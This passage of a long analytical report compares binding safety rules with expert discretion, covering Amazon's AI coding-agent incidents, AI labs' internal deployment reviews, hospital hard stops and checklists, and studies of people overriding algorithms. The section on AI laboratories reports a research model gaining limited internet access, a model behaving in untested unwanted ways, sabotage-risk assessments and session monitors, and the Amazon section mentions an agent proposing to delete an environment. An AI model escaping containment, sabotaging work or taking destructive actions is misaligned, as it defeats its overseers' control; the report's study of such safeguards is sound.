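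Companies also add checks after purely human mistakes, so The Decoder's objection that the new safeguards fit poorly with the claim of user error is weak. Quinn (2026), who advises companies on their AWS bills, makes a better objection in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. He points out that the region was AWS's separate operation in mainland China, so the service was down for that entire operation. He also complains that Amazon protected the reputation of its AI tool at the expense of its engineers.

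Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, agrees with Amazon that the engineer is responsible, much as someone who deletes two lines of code cannot blame the text editor. But he adds that agents can do damage that developers do not expect until it happens to them, and that Amazon was strongly encouraging their use. Unlike a text editor, an agent can propose deleting the environment. When an engineer gives an agent his own permissions, they may not be as safe as they were for him, because the agent may use them to do things he would never have thought of.

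#### The engineers' petition

By 12 February 2026, before the December interruption became public, the press had reported on the forum thread in which about 1,500 employees backed Claude Code. According to Slashdot, Amazon said that roughly 70 per cent of its software engineers had used Kiro, but this figure does not distinguish engineers who liked the program from those told to use it. Nobody whose complaint reached the press appears to have argued that Claude Code would be safer.

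#### The March outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts on Amazon's retail site for about six hours. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this was one of four high-severity incidents in a week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, then asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting.

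In a briefing note for that meeting, seen by the Financial Times, Amazon described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. The newspaper saw two versions of the note, and the reference to AI-assisted changes had been removed before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the site.

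Amazon answered that the incidents were unrelated, that only one had involved an AI tool, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI", saying that its systems had let one user's error spread further than it should have. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

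The two sides are partly talking about different things, because "AI-assisted changes" include those an engineer types himself after asking a chatbot for advice, while "AI-written code" does not. By Amazon's own account, the tool gave bad advice, the engineer believed it, and then nothing stopped the mistake from spreading. Calling this a user error covers the last two failures but leaves out the tool's bad advice.

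The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. In the passage that Orosz quotes, the Financial Times reported Treadwell as saying that junior and mid-level engineers "require" more senior colleagues to sign off any AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* added the word "now", which implies that the rule was new. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, a denial that would still hold if the requirement were an old one. But Amazon also told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, which contradicts the Financial Times.

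A different measure may explain some of the confusion. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon covering 335 of the systems that matter most to shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before it went live. If these conditions applied to every change, whether or not it involved AI, staff could have needed many more approvals while Amazon truthfully denied having a rule aimed at AI. Such a review is also easier to run, because nobody has to establish whether a chatbot contributed to the change.

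Quinn remarks that Amazon's remedy, reviews, depends on the kind of people the company has been laying off. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and 16,000 more in January 2026.

#### Opening up and cooling down

In May 2026 Amazon gave its engineers access to Claude Code and Codex. Tangermann, in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, attributes the decision to growing calls from employees. If Amazon had marked Codex "Do Not Use" for safety reasons, either the program or the protections around it must have improved by then, but if its reasons were commercial, the risk could have stayed the same.

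Amazon also withdrew Kirorank that month, an unofficial internal leaderboard that ranked staff by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process and by which suppliers charge. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) relays reports that employees had been running agents on pointless tasks to climb the leaderboard, which raised worries about wasted computing costs. This is gaming, which means meeting a measured target in a way that defeats its purpose, and it happened even though the leaderboard was voluntary.

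On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers. Terk Terkowitz, a senior engineer and vice president, introduced it in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) and wrote that counts of tokens or code changes are "deeply flawed" measures and could do harm as targets. An engineer whose work does not benefit from current AI tools should document why, tell colleagues and take it to a manager, since this is "a finding, not a failing". Senior engineers from across the company wrote the new guideline for the developer role and left out detailed AI practices because any definition would soon look out of date.

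Engineers thus gained a recognised way to decline AI for a particular kind of work. This resembles what Adler and Borys meant by repair, because the company can now learn about its tools from a refusal. It is unclear how freely engineers will use this option. In the same memo, Terkowitz warned that those who do not learn to use AI risk being left behind and, as Osmonbekov reports, asked managers to find out why the lowest tenth of AI users on their teams use it so little. The company still tracks use because it believes that higher use is associated with good results. An engineer who makes a careful written case against the tools may therefore still be among the low users whom managers were asked to look into.

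#### What the case can show about cause

The evidence does not establish that pushing engineers to use AI caused Amazon's system failures, although the order of events suggests it. With a target of 80 per cent weekly use, AI would have been in the background of most incidents even if it were harmless. Measuring any added risk would require the rate of failure per change with and without AI, for changes of similar size and difficulty, and neither Amazon's statements nor the press reports provide it. Two rounds of layoffs in the same months may also have contributed. It is also possible that the incidents came to light because AI was involved, since an ordinary failure in a cost calculator would hardly have made the news.

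The case does not show that the usage target contributed to the December or March incidents either, since nobody has reported that the engineers were using AI because they had to. It also does not show that the petition changed the policy. The dates fit, but Amazon may have had other reasons to loosen it in May.

The Amazon case is good evidence on a narrower point, the limits of controlling which AI programs engineers can use. The program involved in the December interruption was the one Amazon recommended, so an approved list could not have prevented it. A limit on what any program may delete, or a second person's approval, might well have done so, and Amazon added peer review afterwards. In the March incident, the fault similarly lay in the information the tool had read and in how far one engineer's mistake could spread. Amazon's own account attributes both incidents to weaknesses in access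 and safeguards, which the company controlled. That account is a more reliable guide to what went wrong than the argument over whom to blame.

### AI laboratories: gates between research and staff use

Staff at the companies that build the most advanced models use AI systems that nobody outside has yet tried. A law firm worries mainly about what its lawyers put into a chatbot, but a laboratory also has to worry about what an unreleased model might do with the access its staff give it. The laboratories have not left their researchers to judge these tools for themselves, even though the researchers know more about the models than anyone else and so have the strongest case of any experts for being trusted to.

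OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. A model must pass a review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, written arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and frontier training now runs without live internet access.

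Researchers cannot waive those limits, which came after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. The company can now stop a job's output from a central point within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.

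In September 2025, Google DeepMind similarly extended its safety reviews, calling for one before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The following month, Anthropic instead reported on a model its staff were already using heavily, Claude Opus 4. It assessed the risk that the model might act on its own to sabotage important work and thereby contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged that risk to be very low but not negligible.

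All three companies write their own rules and judge whether they have kept them, an arrangement Freidson distrusted among doctors. They differ a little from a doctor who overlooks a colleague's mistake, because they may be the first harmed when a model misbehaves on their systems. But each also gains from getting its best model to its researchers quickly, so a review that delays this hurts the company running it.

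A review before staff use catches only the failures that someone has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused staff access, built new tests from the incidents, and began monitoring whole sessions rather than only single actions. It then restored limited access. According to IT Brief New Zealand, one fault was that the model followed its instructions less reliably as a session went on, and OpenAI changed its training to correct this.

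OpenAI learned of these failures because it had let some staff use the model. If it had withheld the model until it passed every test, it would have kept running tests that could not detect the problem. This is a reason to combine the review with a small first group of users and a quick way to withdraw access. That approach assumes that the first failures will be small, which seems reasonable for a model with narrow permissions but much less so for one that can reach a company's whole network.

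Under the revised arrangement, staff can inspect what the model has done and see when the monitor intervened. If the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. Letting the user override the monitor makes sense because they know what the task was for and can recognise a false alarm. But the user also wants the result, and after a model has worked on a problem for many hours, they are often the person who would lose most by stopping it.

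## When does a binding safety rule work better than individual judgment?

The strongest evidence comes from medicine, and most of it is older than today's AI tools. For decades hospitals have tried to get doctors to wash their hands, follow checklists and avoid dangerous drug combinations, and researchers have measured the results, sometimes in randomised trials. We can learn something from these studies about how trained people behave when a rule takes a decision away from them, but not about how good an AI model's advice is, because the rules relied on paper forms and fairly simple software.

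### A block that worked and delayed treatment

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, are much more likely to bleed. Hospital ordering programs usually show a warning when a doctor prescribes both, but doctors see so many warnings that they dismiss most of them. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested whether blocking the order would work better and published the results in 2010.

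The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals, where the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to two groups. One group kept the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist telephoned anyone who had ordered both drugs. The other group got what the researchers called a "nearly hard stop", a message that the program could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get past it only by phoning the pharmacist or by entering one particular reason, the prevention of a pneumonia that attacks people with weakened immune systems.

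The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2 per cent of the alerts in the blocked group (111 of 194) and 13.5 per cent in the other group (20 of 148). In February 2007 the ethics board ended the trial early because four patients in the blocked group had waited up to three days for a drug they needed immediately. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin.

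Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says that none of the four came to harm. But David Bates, who wrote an editorial on the trial, noted that the antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, he thought that going without it was more dangerous for those patients than taking the two drugs together. The ethics board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the block was so certain to work that it would be wrong to leave half the clinicians without it.

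The block made the two drugs hard to prescribe together. This helped most patients, who were better off without the combination, but harmed some who needed it. The program had little more than the drugs' names to distinguish between these patients. Even with pharmacists phoning to object, about 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. The designers had foreseen one good reason and built a shortcut for it. Clinicians with a different reason had to phone, and Strom thought the delays probably happened because they got distracted and never made the call.

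The order normally stood unless the pharmacist persuaded the doctor to cancel it, but under the block it lapsed unless the doctor rang. A forgotten phone call would previously have left a patient on both drugs, and now it left the patient without one of them. The researchers might have avoided some of the delays by automatically sending every unresolved order to a pharmacist, so that somebody had to decide.

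The trial could not detect this problem because it counted a response as desired whether a doctor dropped an unnecessary order or forgot about an essential one. The researchers also counted orders rather than bleeds, so nobody knows how much bleeding the block prevented. The hospitals abandoned the block and went back to phone calls from pharmacists. Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, for cases such as prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

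### Blocks with and without a way out

Other studies of alerts are mostly favourable but not very strong. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs, which suggests that the weaker designs overstate the benefit. Only ten or eleven studies (the paper gives both numbers) measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

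TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a review of hard stops by researchers at Yale. Four of the studies compared a hard stop with a warning that users could click past, and the hard stop did better in three. None compared how often each kind of alert led to harm, which the Philadelphia trial suggests is the outcome to measure. Some users also worked around the stops. In one study, clinicians avoided a chemotherapy note template because it would not let them continue without stating the purpose of the treatment. In another, the researchers suspected users of entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. A false value may do more harm than an ignored warning, since the next doctor to open the record will rely on it.

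The University of North Carolina's hospital allowed exceptions from the start in its hard stop on tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea but also lives harmlessly in some people. If doctors test a patient whose diarrhoea comes from laxatives, they may find the bacterium and prescribe antibiotics for an infection the patient doesn't have. An ordinary warning in 2020 had no effect. From May 2022 the ordering program blocked any test that went against the guidelines unless a specialist in antibiotic use approved it.

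*Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) covers the 85 such orders that clinicians placed up to November. The specialists reviewed 53 and approved 33 of them. They thought the guideline was wrong for most of the patients they reviewed, and a block without exceptions would have stopped all 33 tests. Their 20 refusals seem to have been safe. None of those patients later received antibiotics for the infection, and the only one who needed a test during the same stay tested negative.

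Clinicians got the other 32 tests done with someone else's approval or with none. A senior doctor emailed 18 of them to ask why, and three had not known that they needed a specialist's approval. The share of blocked orders that avoided the specialists fell from 53 per cent in the first month to 33 per cent in the sixth. Presumably the emails helped, and so did clinicians learning that the specialists often said yes.

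Westchester Medical Center in New York State first tried a warning, then a block that allowed no test while a patient was taking laxatives. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts*, found that the warning did not lower the hospital's infection rate, even though a doctor spent six months contacting everyone who ignored it. The block lowered the rate quickly, but the rate depends on positive tests, so forbidding tests will lower it whether or not fewer patients are ill. Hospitals with high rates also face financial penalties. The North Carolina results are more convincing because the researchers checked what became of the patients whose tests the specialists had refused.

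### The same infection rules in Michigan and England

A central line is a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood through it and cause infection. Doctors can prevent most of these infections by washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, preferring the vein under the collarbone, and removing lines the patient no longer needs. The evidence for these steps is strong, but for years doctors followed them inconsistently.

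More than 100 intensive care units, nearly all of them in Michigan, joined a programme to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines. According to *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006), their average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of central line use to 1.4 within 18 months. After three months, the typical unit was reporting none.

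*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) attributes the Michigan programme's success to how it got clinicians to bind themselves, while some popular accounts credited a simple checklist. Units joined voluntarily, 40 at first and then others as word spread. Each wrote its own version of the checklist around the agreed steps. A nurse watched the doctor insert the line and could stop the procedure if the doctor skipped a step, which was a radical change in who could correct whom. Some doctors rang the programme's leaders to accuse them of stirring up a revolution among nurses.

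The programme used enforcement as well as persuasion. If a unit failed to send in its infection figures, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and a unit that still refused would have had to leave the programme. The leaders also told nurses to ring them if a doctor would not stop. No nurse ever did, but some said that threatening to ring was enough.

This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed afterwards, two of its five authors had led the programme, and nobody had observed the units at the time. The hospitals reported their own infection figures, and the original study had no comparison group. Later research supports the result. Deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan than in the surrounding region, and a randomised trial elsewhere found that the programme did better than the general downward trend.

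From 2009 to 2011 England's National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, ran a copy of the Michigan programme, called Matching Michigan. *'Matching Michigan'*, by Bion, Richardson and colleagues, reported that the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48, almost exactly Michigan's final figure. But the rate fell no faster after staff were trained. Infections caught before patients reached intensive care, which the programme did not address, fell at the same pace, and units waiting to join improved as quickly as those already in it. Bion and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement was probably part of a wider trend.

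To find out why, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, observed 19 English units for about 910 hours and interviewed 98 staff. Of the 17 units in the programme, staff in one said it had transformed their work, and staff in five said it had helped along something they were already doing. The other 11 had changed little. The government had adopted most of the same steps as policy two years before the programme began, and staff widely saw the government's infection targets as harsh. One consultant said the programme was "dumped on top of us from above", and in another unit somebody had crossed out the title on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan".

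English units had also started with about half of Michigan's infection rate, so they had less to gain. But the hostility did harm too. Some units with high infection rates dismissed the figures as bad data. In one, a junior doctor described putting in central lines with gloves as the only protective clothing, because one consultant did it that way and allowed nothing else. That consultant's individual judgment put patients at risk.

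The transformed unit had been just as complacent until it counted its infections and found far more than anyone expected. A young consultant then made everyone follow the checklist and had a nurse watch the consultants as well as the juniors. The unit's infection rate fell to zero. The rule was at least as strict as in other units, since the steps were the same and the nurse could interrupt anybody. The difference was that the unit's own doctors enforced it on themselves.

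Rules imposed from above may still work. England's infection rate fell by about 60 per cent during years in which staff complained about central targets. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think the successive campaigns and policies probably had a cumulative effect, though nobody can separate their contributions. Clinicians may have resented the pressure and still washed their hands more carefully.

### Surgical checklists and sepsis protocols

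Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams paused before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room to confirm items such as the patient's identity and whether antibiotics had been given. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The study compared each hospital only with its own past, so some of the improvement might have come from the attention of being studied.

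Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to use a checklist and from 2010 made them publish how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

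Ontario's hospitals had reported almost perfect compliance. In an editorial on the study, the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the teams had probably not really used the checklist, since ticking a box is much easier than stopping to talk. This fits the English intensive care study, in which only two of 17 units consistently used a checklist during the procedure itself. However, Urbach and colleagues did not watch any operations, so Leape's explanation is an inference. Ontario's death rate before the change was also about half that of the eight hospitals, and three months is a short time for surgical teams to learn a new habit.

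New York's sepsis rule is the best example of a compulsory rule that may have saved lives. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. In 2013, after 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of sepsis that doctors had missed, the state required every hospital to adopt a protocol for recognising and treating sepsis, train staff to follow it, and report the results. *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) compared New York with four states that had no such rule, using about a million hospital admissions.

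Sepsis death rates fell in all five states, but they fell further in New York, from 26.3 to 22 per cent, than in the other states, where they went from 22 to 19.1 per cent. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that New York's death rate two and a half years later was 3.2 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have expected. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1 to 5.4 points. New York also started with a higher death rate, so it had more room to improve, and if its hospitals began recording milder cases as sepsis, the rate would have fallen even if no more patients survived. Even so, a result on this scale, with comparison states, is hard to dismiss.

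### Four points of comparison

The cases differ in how well people understood the hazard, how many patients were legitimate exceptions, how quickly staff could get an exception, and whether staff regarded the rule as their own.

| Rule | Hazard | Legitimate exceptions | Getting an exception | Whose rule staff took it to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on two drugs, Philadelphia | Well understood | Enough to matter | A phone call, which some never made | The hospital's |
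| Block on tests, North Carolina | Well understood | 33 of 53 reviewed orders | A specialist's approval | The hospital's, with growing acceptance |
| Central lines, Michigan | Well understood | Few | Settled at the bedside | The unit's own |
| Central lines, England | Well understood | Few | Settled at the bedside | Often the government's |
| Surgical checklist, Ontario | Many hazards on one list | Few | Rarely needed | Probably the province's |
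| Sepsis protocols, New York | Understood in outline | Some, such as patients who tolerate fluids badly | No software blocked the doctor | The state's, in each hospital's version |

A binding safety rule requires an understanding of the hazard, but the number of exceptions matters more. Strom picked the drug pair because it was "one of the very, very few" interactions that researchers had shown to matter, and the block still went wrong. Hardly any patient is better off if the doctor has dirty hands, so a handwashing rule can be absolute. A rule against prescribing two interacting drugs needs to allow exceptions, because a patient with a dangerous infection may well be better off taking both.

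An exception is only useful if people know about it and can get it in time. North Carolina limits a first opioid prescription to five days for acute pain and seven after surgery, but lets doctors write a second one of any length. Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, interviewed 38 prescribers and found that many were still asking how refills fitted in two years after the law passed. Their employers had mostly sent them emails about the law and the penalties. An exception can also fail because the person who must grant it has no time, which would be a danger in any sign-off rule like the one reported at Amazon. Waiting does much more harm when a patient needs an antibiotic tonight than when a doctor is deciding whether to run a laboratory test.

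The evidence on ownership is weaker because it rests mostly on interviews and after-the-fact explanations. New York's rule came from the state and still seems to have worked, perhaps because each hospital could write its own protocol. Ownership probably matters most where nobody can check whether people are doing the work. For example, a surgeon can tick every item on a checklist without listening to the answers. Hard stops depend less on goodwill than checklists do because the computer blocks the order, although users who are annoyed enough can still enter false data.

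### Two rules for AI

Many firms and hospitals forbid staff to put client or patient data into public chatbots. A binding rule works well here because the danger is well understood, the damage is permanent, and there are few legitimate exceptions. A lawyer who wants help with a client's agreement seldom needs a public chatbot, since a program that the firm has under contract will usually do the job. The best way to handle exceptions is therefore to have a good approved tool already on the lawyer's computer, so that nobody has to ask permission.

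If the employer supplies no such tool, the ban looks more like the Philadelphia block. Some of those patients needed an antibiotic that had no equal substitute, and the program stopped the order without making sure that anyone met their need for treatment. A lawyer's missed deadline is much less serious, but the ban would have the same design fault.

Staff could easily come to see a ban on putting identifiable data into chatbots as their own rule, because doctors and lawyers had a duty of confidentiality long before these tools existed. The prescribers Blackburn and colleagues interviewed found talks by pharmacists and pain specialists particularly helpful, and some described the official briefings as all stick. A firm could similarly ask a respected partner to explain the ban and have someone available to answer questions about borderline cases. With that support, an absolute ban, backed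 by software that blocks uploads, is better than leaving the choice to each lawyer.

A hospital might also stop doctors from overriding an AI model's recommendation. This would be much more restrictive than the Philadelphia block, which ruled out one combination and left the doctor every other treatment. Here the doctor could use only the treatment the model picked. To justify the rule, the hospital would have to know that the model is right more often than its doctors for every kind of patient the rule covers, and check again whenever the supplier updates the model.

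Legitimate exceptions would be common and hard to list in advance, because many depend on facts missing from the record. The designers in Philadelphia were dealing with only two drugs and still foresaw only one of the good reasons for combining them. Doctors would need someone qualified to judge each case and grant exceptions within minutes, day or night. They would also have little reason to regard the model's advice as their own rule, since it came from a supplier and they might not be able to see how it was produced.

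The case for such a block is that doctors also override good advice, sometimes with fatal results. In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians who got only a phone call from a pharmacist reordered the drug more than 86 per cent of the time, and they can hardly all have had a good reason. A hospital can instead let the doctor's order go ahead and have a pharmacist or a second doctor review the disagreement straight away, which is roughly what the Philadelphia hospitals went back to. For the few actions where a mistake would do far more harm than a delay, such as ordering ten times the normal maximum dose, it can hold the order until the second person agrees. Such a limit is based on what is known about the drug, so it would be just as sound without a model.

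A block would also remove the record that overrides leave. The 33 tests that specialists approved in North Carolina gave the hospital a list of cases where its guideline did not fit the patient. Without such a list, a hospital would learn where the model was wrong only after patients were harmed.

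## When experts overrule an AI tool, are they usually right?

When a hospital lets doctors override an AI tool, they can correct its mistakes, but they will also change some right answers to wrong ones. Researchers have tried to measure both effects among recruiters, judges and radiologists. Most of the recruiters and judges who overruled a tool seem to have made things worse, though a minority of the judges did better than the tool. Whether overrides help depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong.

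### How good overrides have to be

Suppose a tool gives an answer in every case, and an expert can accept or replace it. The tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The expert overrules a share *h* of those wrong answers and corrects a share *r* of the ones overruled. The rest stay wrong, as when a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with another. Overrides therefore correct the tool's error in *e × h × r* of all cases.

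In the remaining *1 − e* of cases the tool is right. The expert overrules a share *f* of these correct answers, and a share *w* of the ones overruled become wrong. The others do no damage, because a case often has more than one acceptable answer. Overrides therefore add an error in *(1 − e) × f × w* of all cases. Discretion cuts errors when it removes more than it adds:

*e × h × r > (1 − e) × f × w*

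Suppose an expert reviews an AI tool's answers in 1,000 cases. The expert overrules 60 per cent of the tool's errors and corrects 80 per cent of those. The expert also overrules 4 per cent of the tool's correct answers and replaces half of those with wrong ones.

| In 1,000 cases | Tool wrong 5% of the time | Tool wrong 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors | 50 | 30 |
| Errors the expert overrules | 30 | 18 |
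| Errors the expert puts right | 24 | 14.4 |
| Correct answers the expert overrules | 38 | 38.8 |
| Correct answers the expert makes wrong | 19 | 19.4 |
| Errors left at the end | 45 | 35 |

With the weaker tool, the expert fixes 24 errors and adds 19, so the total falls from 50 to 45. With the better tool, the expert fixes 14.4 and adds 19.4, so the total rises from 30 to 35. The expert is equally skilled in both cases, but with the better tool there are fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct answers to wrongly overrule. On these figures, the expert fixes as many errors as they add when the tool is wrong 4 per cent of the time.

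The weaker tool was right in 38 of the 68 cases where the expert overruled it. So an expert can be wrong in most overrides and still make the work safer. A hospital therefore also cannot judge its doctors by how often they override the tool.

The condition counts every error as equally harmful. Multiplying each side by the average harm of its errors accounts for differences. With the better tool, overrides still reduce total harm if the errors they fix are, on average, at least 1.35 times as harmful as the errors they add.

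It also treats the expert's habits as fixed, though they probably change as tools improve. People who have seen a tool get hundreds of cases right tend to check it less, so *h*, the share of its errors they catch, falls. With the weaker tool, overrides no longer fix more errors than they add once *h* drops below about 47.5 per cent. But an expert who trusts the tool more will also spoil fewer correct answers, which lowers *f*. If *f* halves to 2 per cent, overrides of the better tool again do more good than harm, fixing 14.4 errors and adding 9.7. An employer has to measure both habits to know which change is larger.

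### Recruiters and a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms bought an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier workers with similar answers had done in the job. Managers saw the rating but could still hire anyone they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer. This mattered because the firms paid for several weeks of training, and the median worker left after 99 days.

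The researchers then looked at exceptions, where a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or chose a red over a yellow or green. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers. A manager who made one standard deviation more exceptions than average hired people who stayed in the job for about 6 per cent less time. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something in an interview that the test had missed, those who made the most should have hired the best workers.

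In the six firms with figures on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers, so greater productivity does not seem to justify choosing people who left sooner. The researchers also compared applicants whom a manager passed over and hired later with those the manager had chosen first. Passed-over greens and yellows stayed 12 to 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

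The main weakness is that the data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes that explanation less likely.

It is harder to say how far the result applies to doctors or engineers. The jobs were simple, and the recruiters seldom supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues think judgment may be more useful in complex work. They mention a study in which research grant reviewers' judgments added information that applicants' CVs did not contain.

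### Judges who overruled a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases in which 62 bail judges decided whether to release a defendant or hold them in jail until trial. The cases were decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The law let judges consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A simple points system, based on facts such as age and previous arrests, recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

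If a judge detains someone whom the program would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released. Similarly, a doctor who treats a patient against a tool's advice never finds out what would have happened otherwise. The researchers addressed this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everybody, and their cases gave a good idea of how the defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. The researchers then compared each judge with the program at the same release rate, so that no judge looked bad merely for being strict or lenient.

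The researchers estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the program. On average, the judges' decisions raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Because judges also care about more than average outcomes, the researchers repeated the analysis with each kind of offence weighted by its cost to society, and found that 91 per cent did worse than the program.

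The other 10 per cent beat the program and tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. The 10 per cent estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. But the skill looks real, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

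The good judges overrode the program about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, a law degree and political party made no clear difference, though former police officers were less likely to be among the good judges. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the program did not have. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. Weaker judges also locked up more low-risk defendants after hearing that somebody else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. Freidson saw something similar in doctors, who trusted their own memorable cases more than general knowledge.

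These judges had little time to gather information that the program lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. A doctor who has examined a patient is much more likely to have information that an AI tool lacks.

Public pressure does not seem to improve overrides either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct changed little. Similarly, a hospital that only tells doctors their overrides are being watched may reduce the number of overrides without improving their quality.

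### Radiologists with and without help

Bail judges work quickly and hear little about how their decisions turn out. Radiologists train for years to read images, so they are a harder test of the case against discretion. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI program's estimate of how likely an abnormality was, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

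The program on its own was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its estimates and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the program's, but on average they did not become more accurate. The program improved their accuracy when it predicted with confidence that nothing was wrong, and reduced it when its predictions were uncertain. The clinical history, which the program never saw, improved their accuracy by about 4 per cent. So the radiologists had useful knowledge of their own but combined it badly with the program's estimates.

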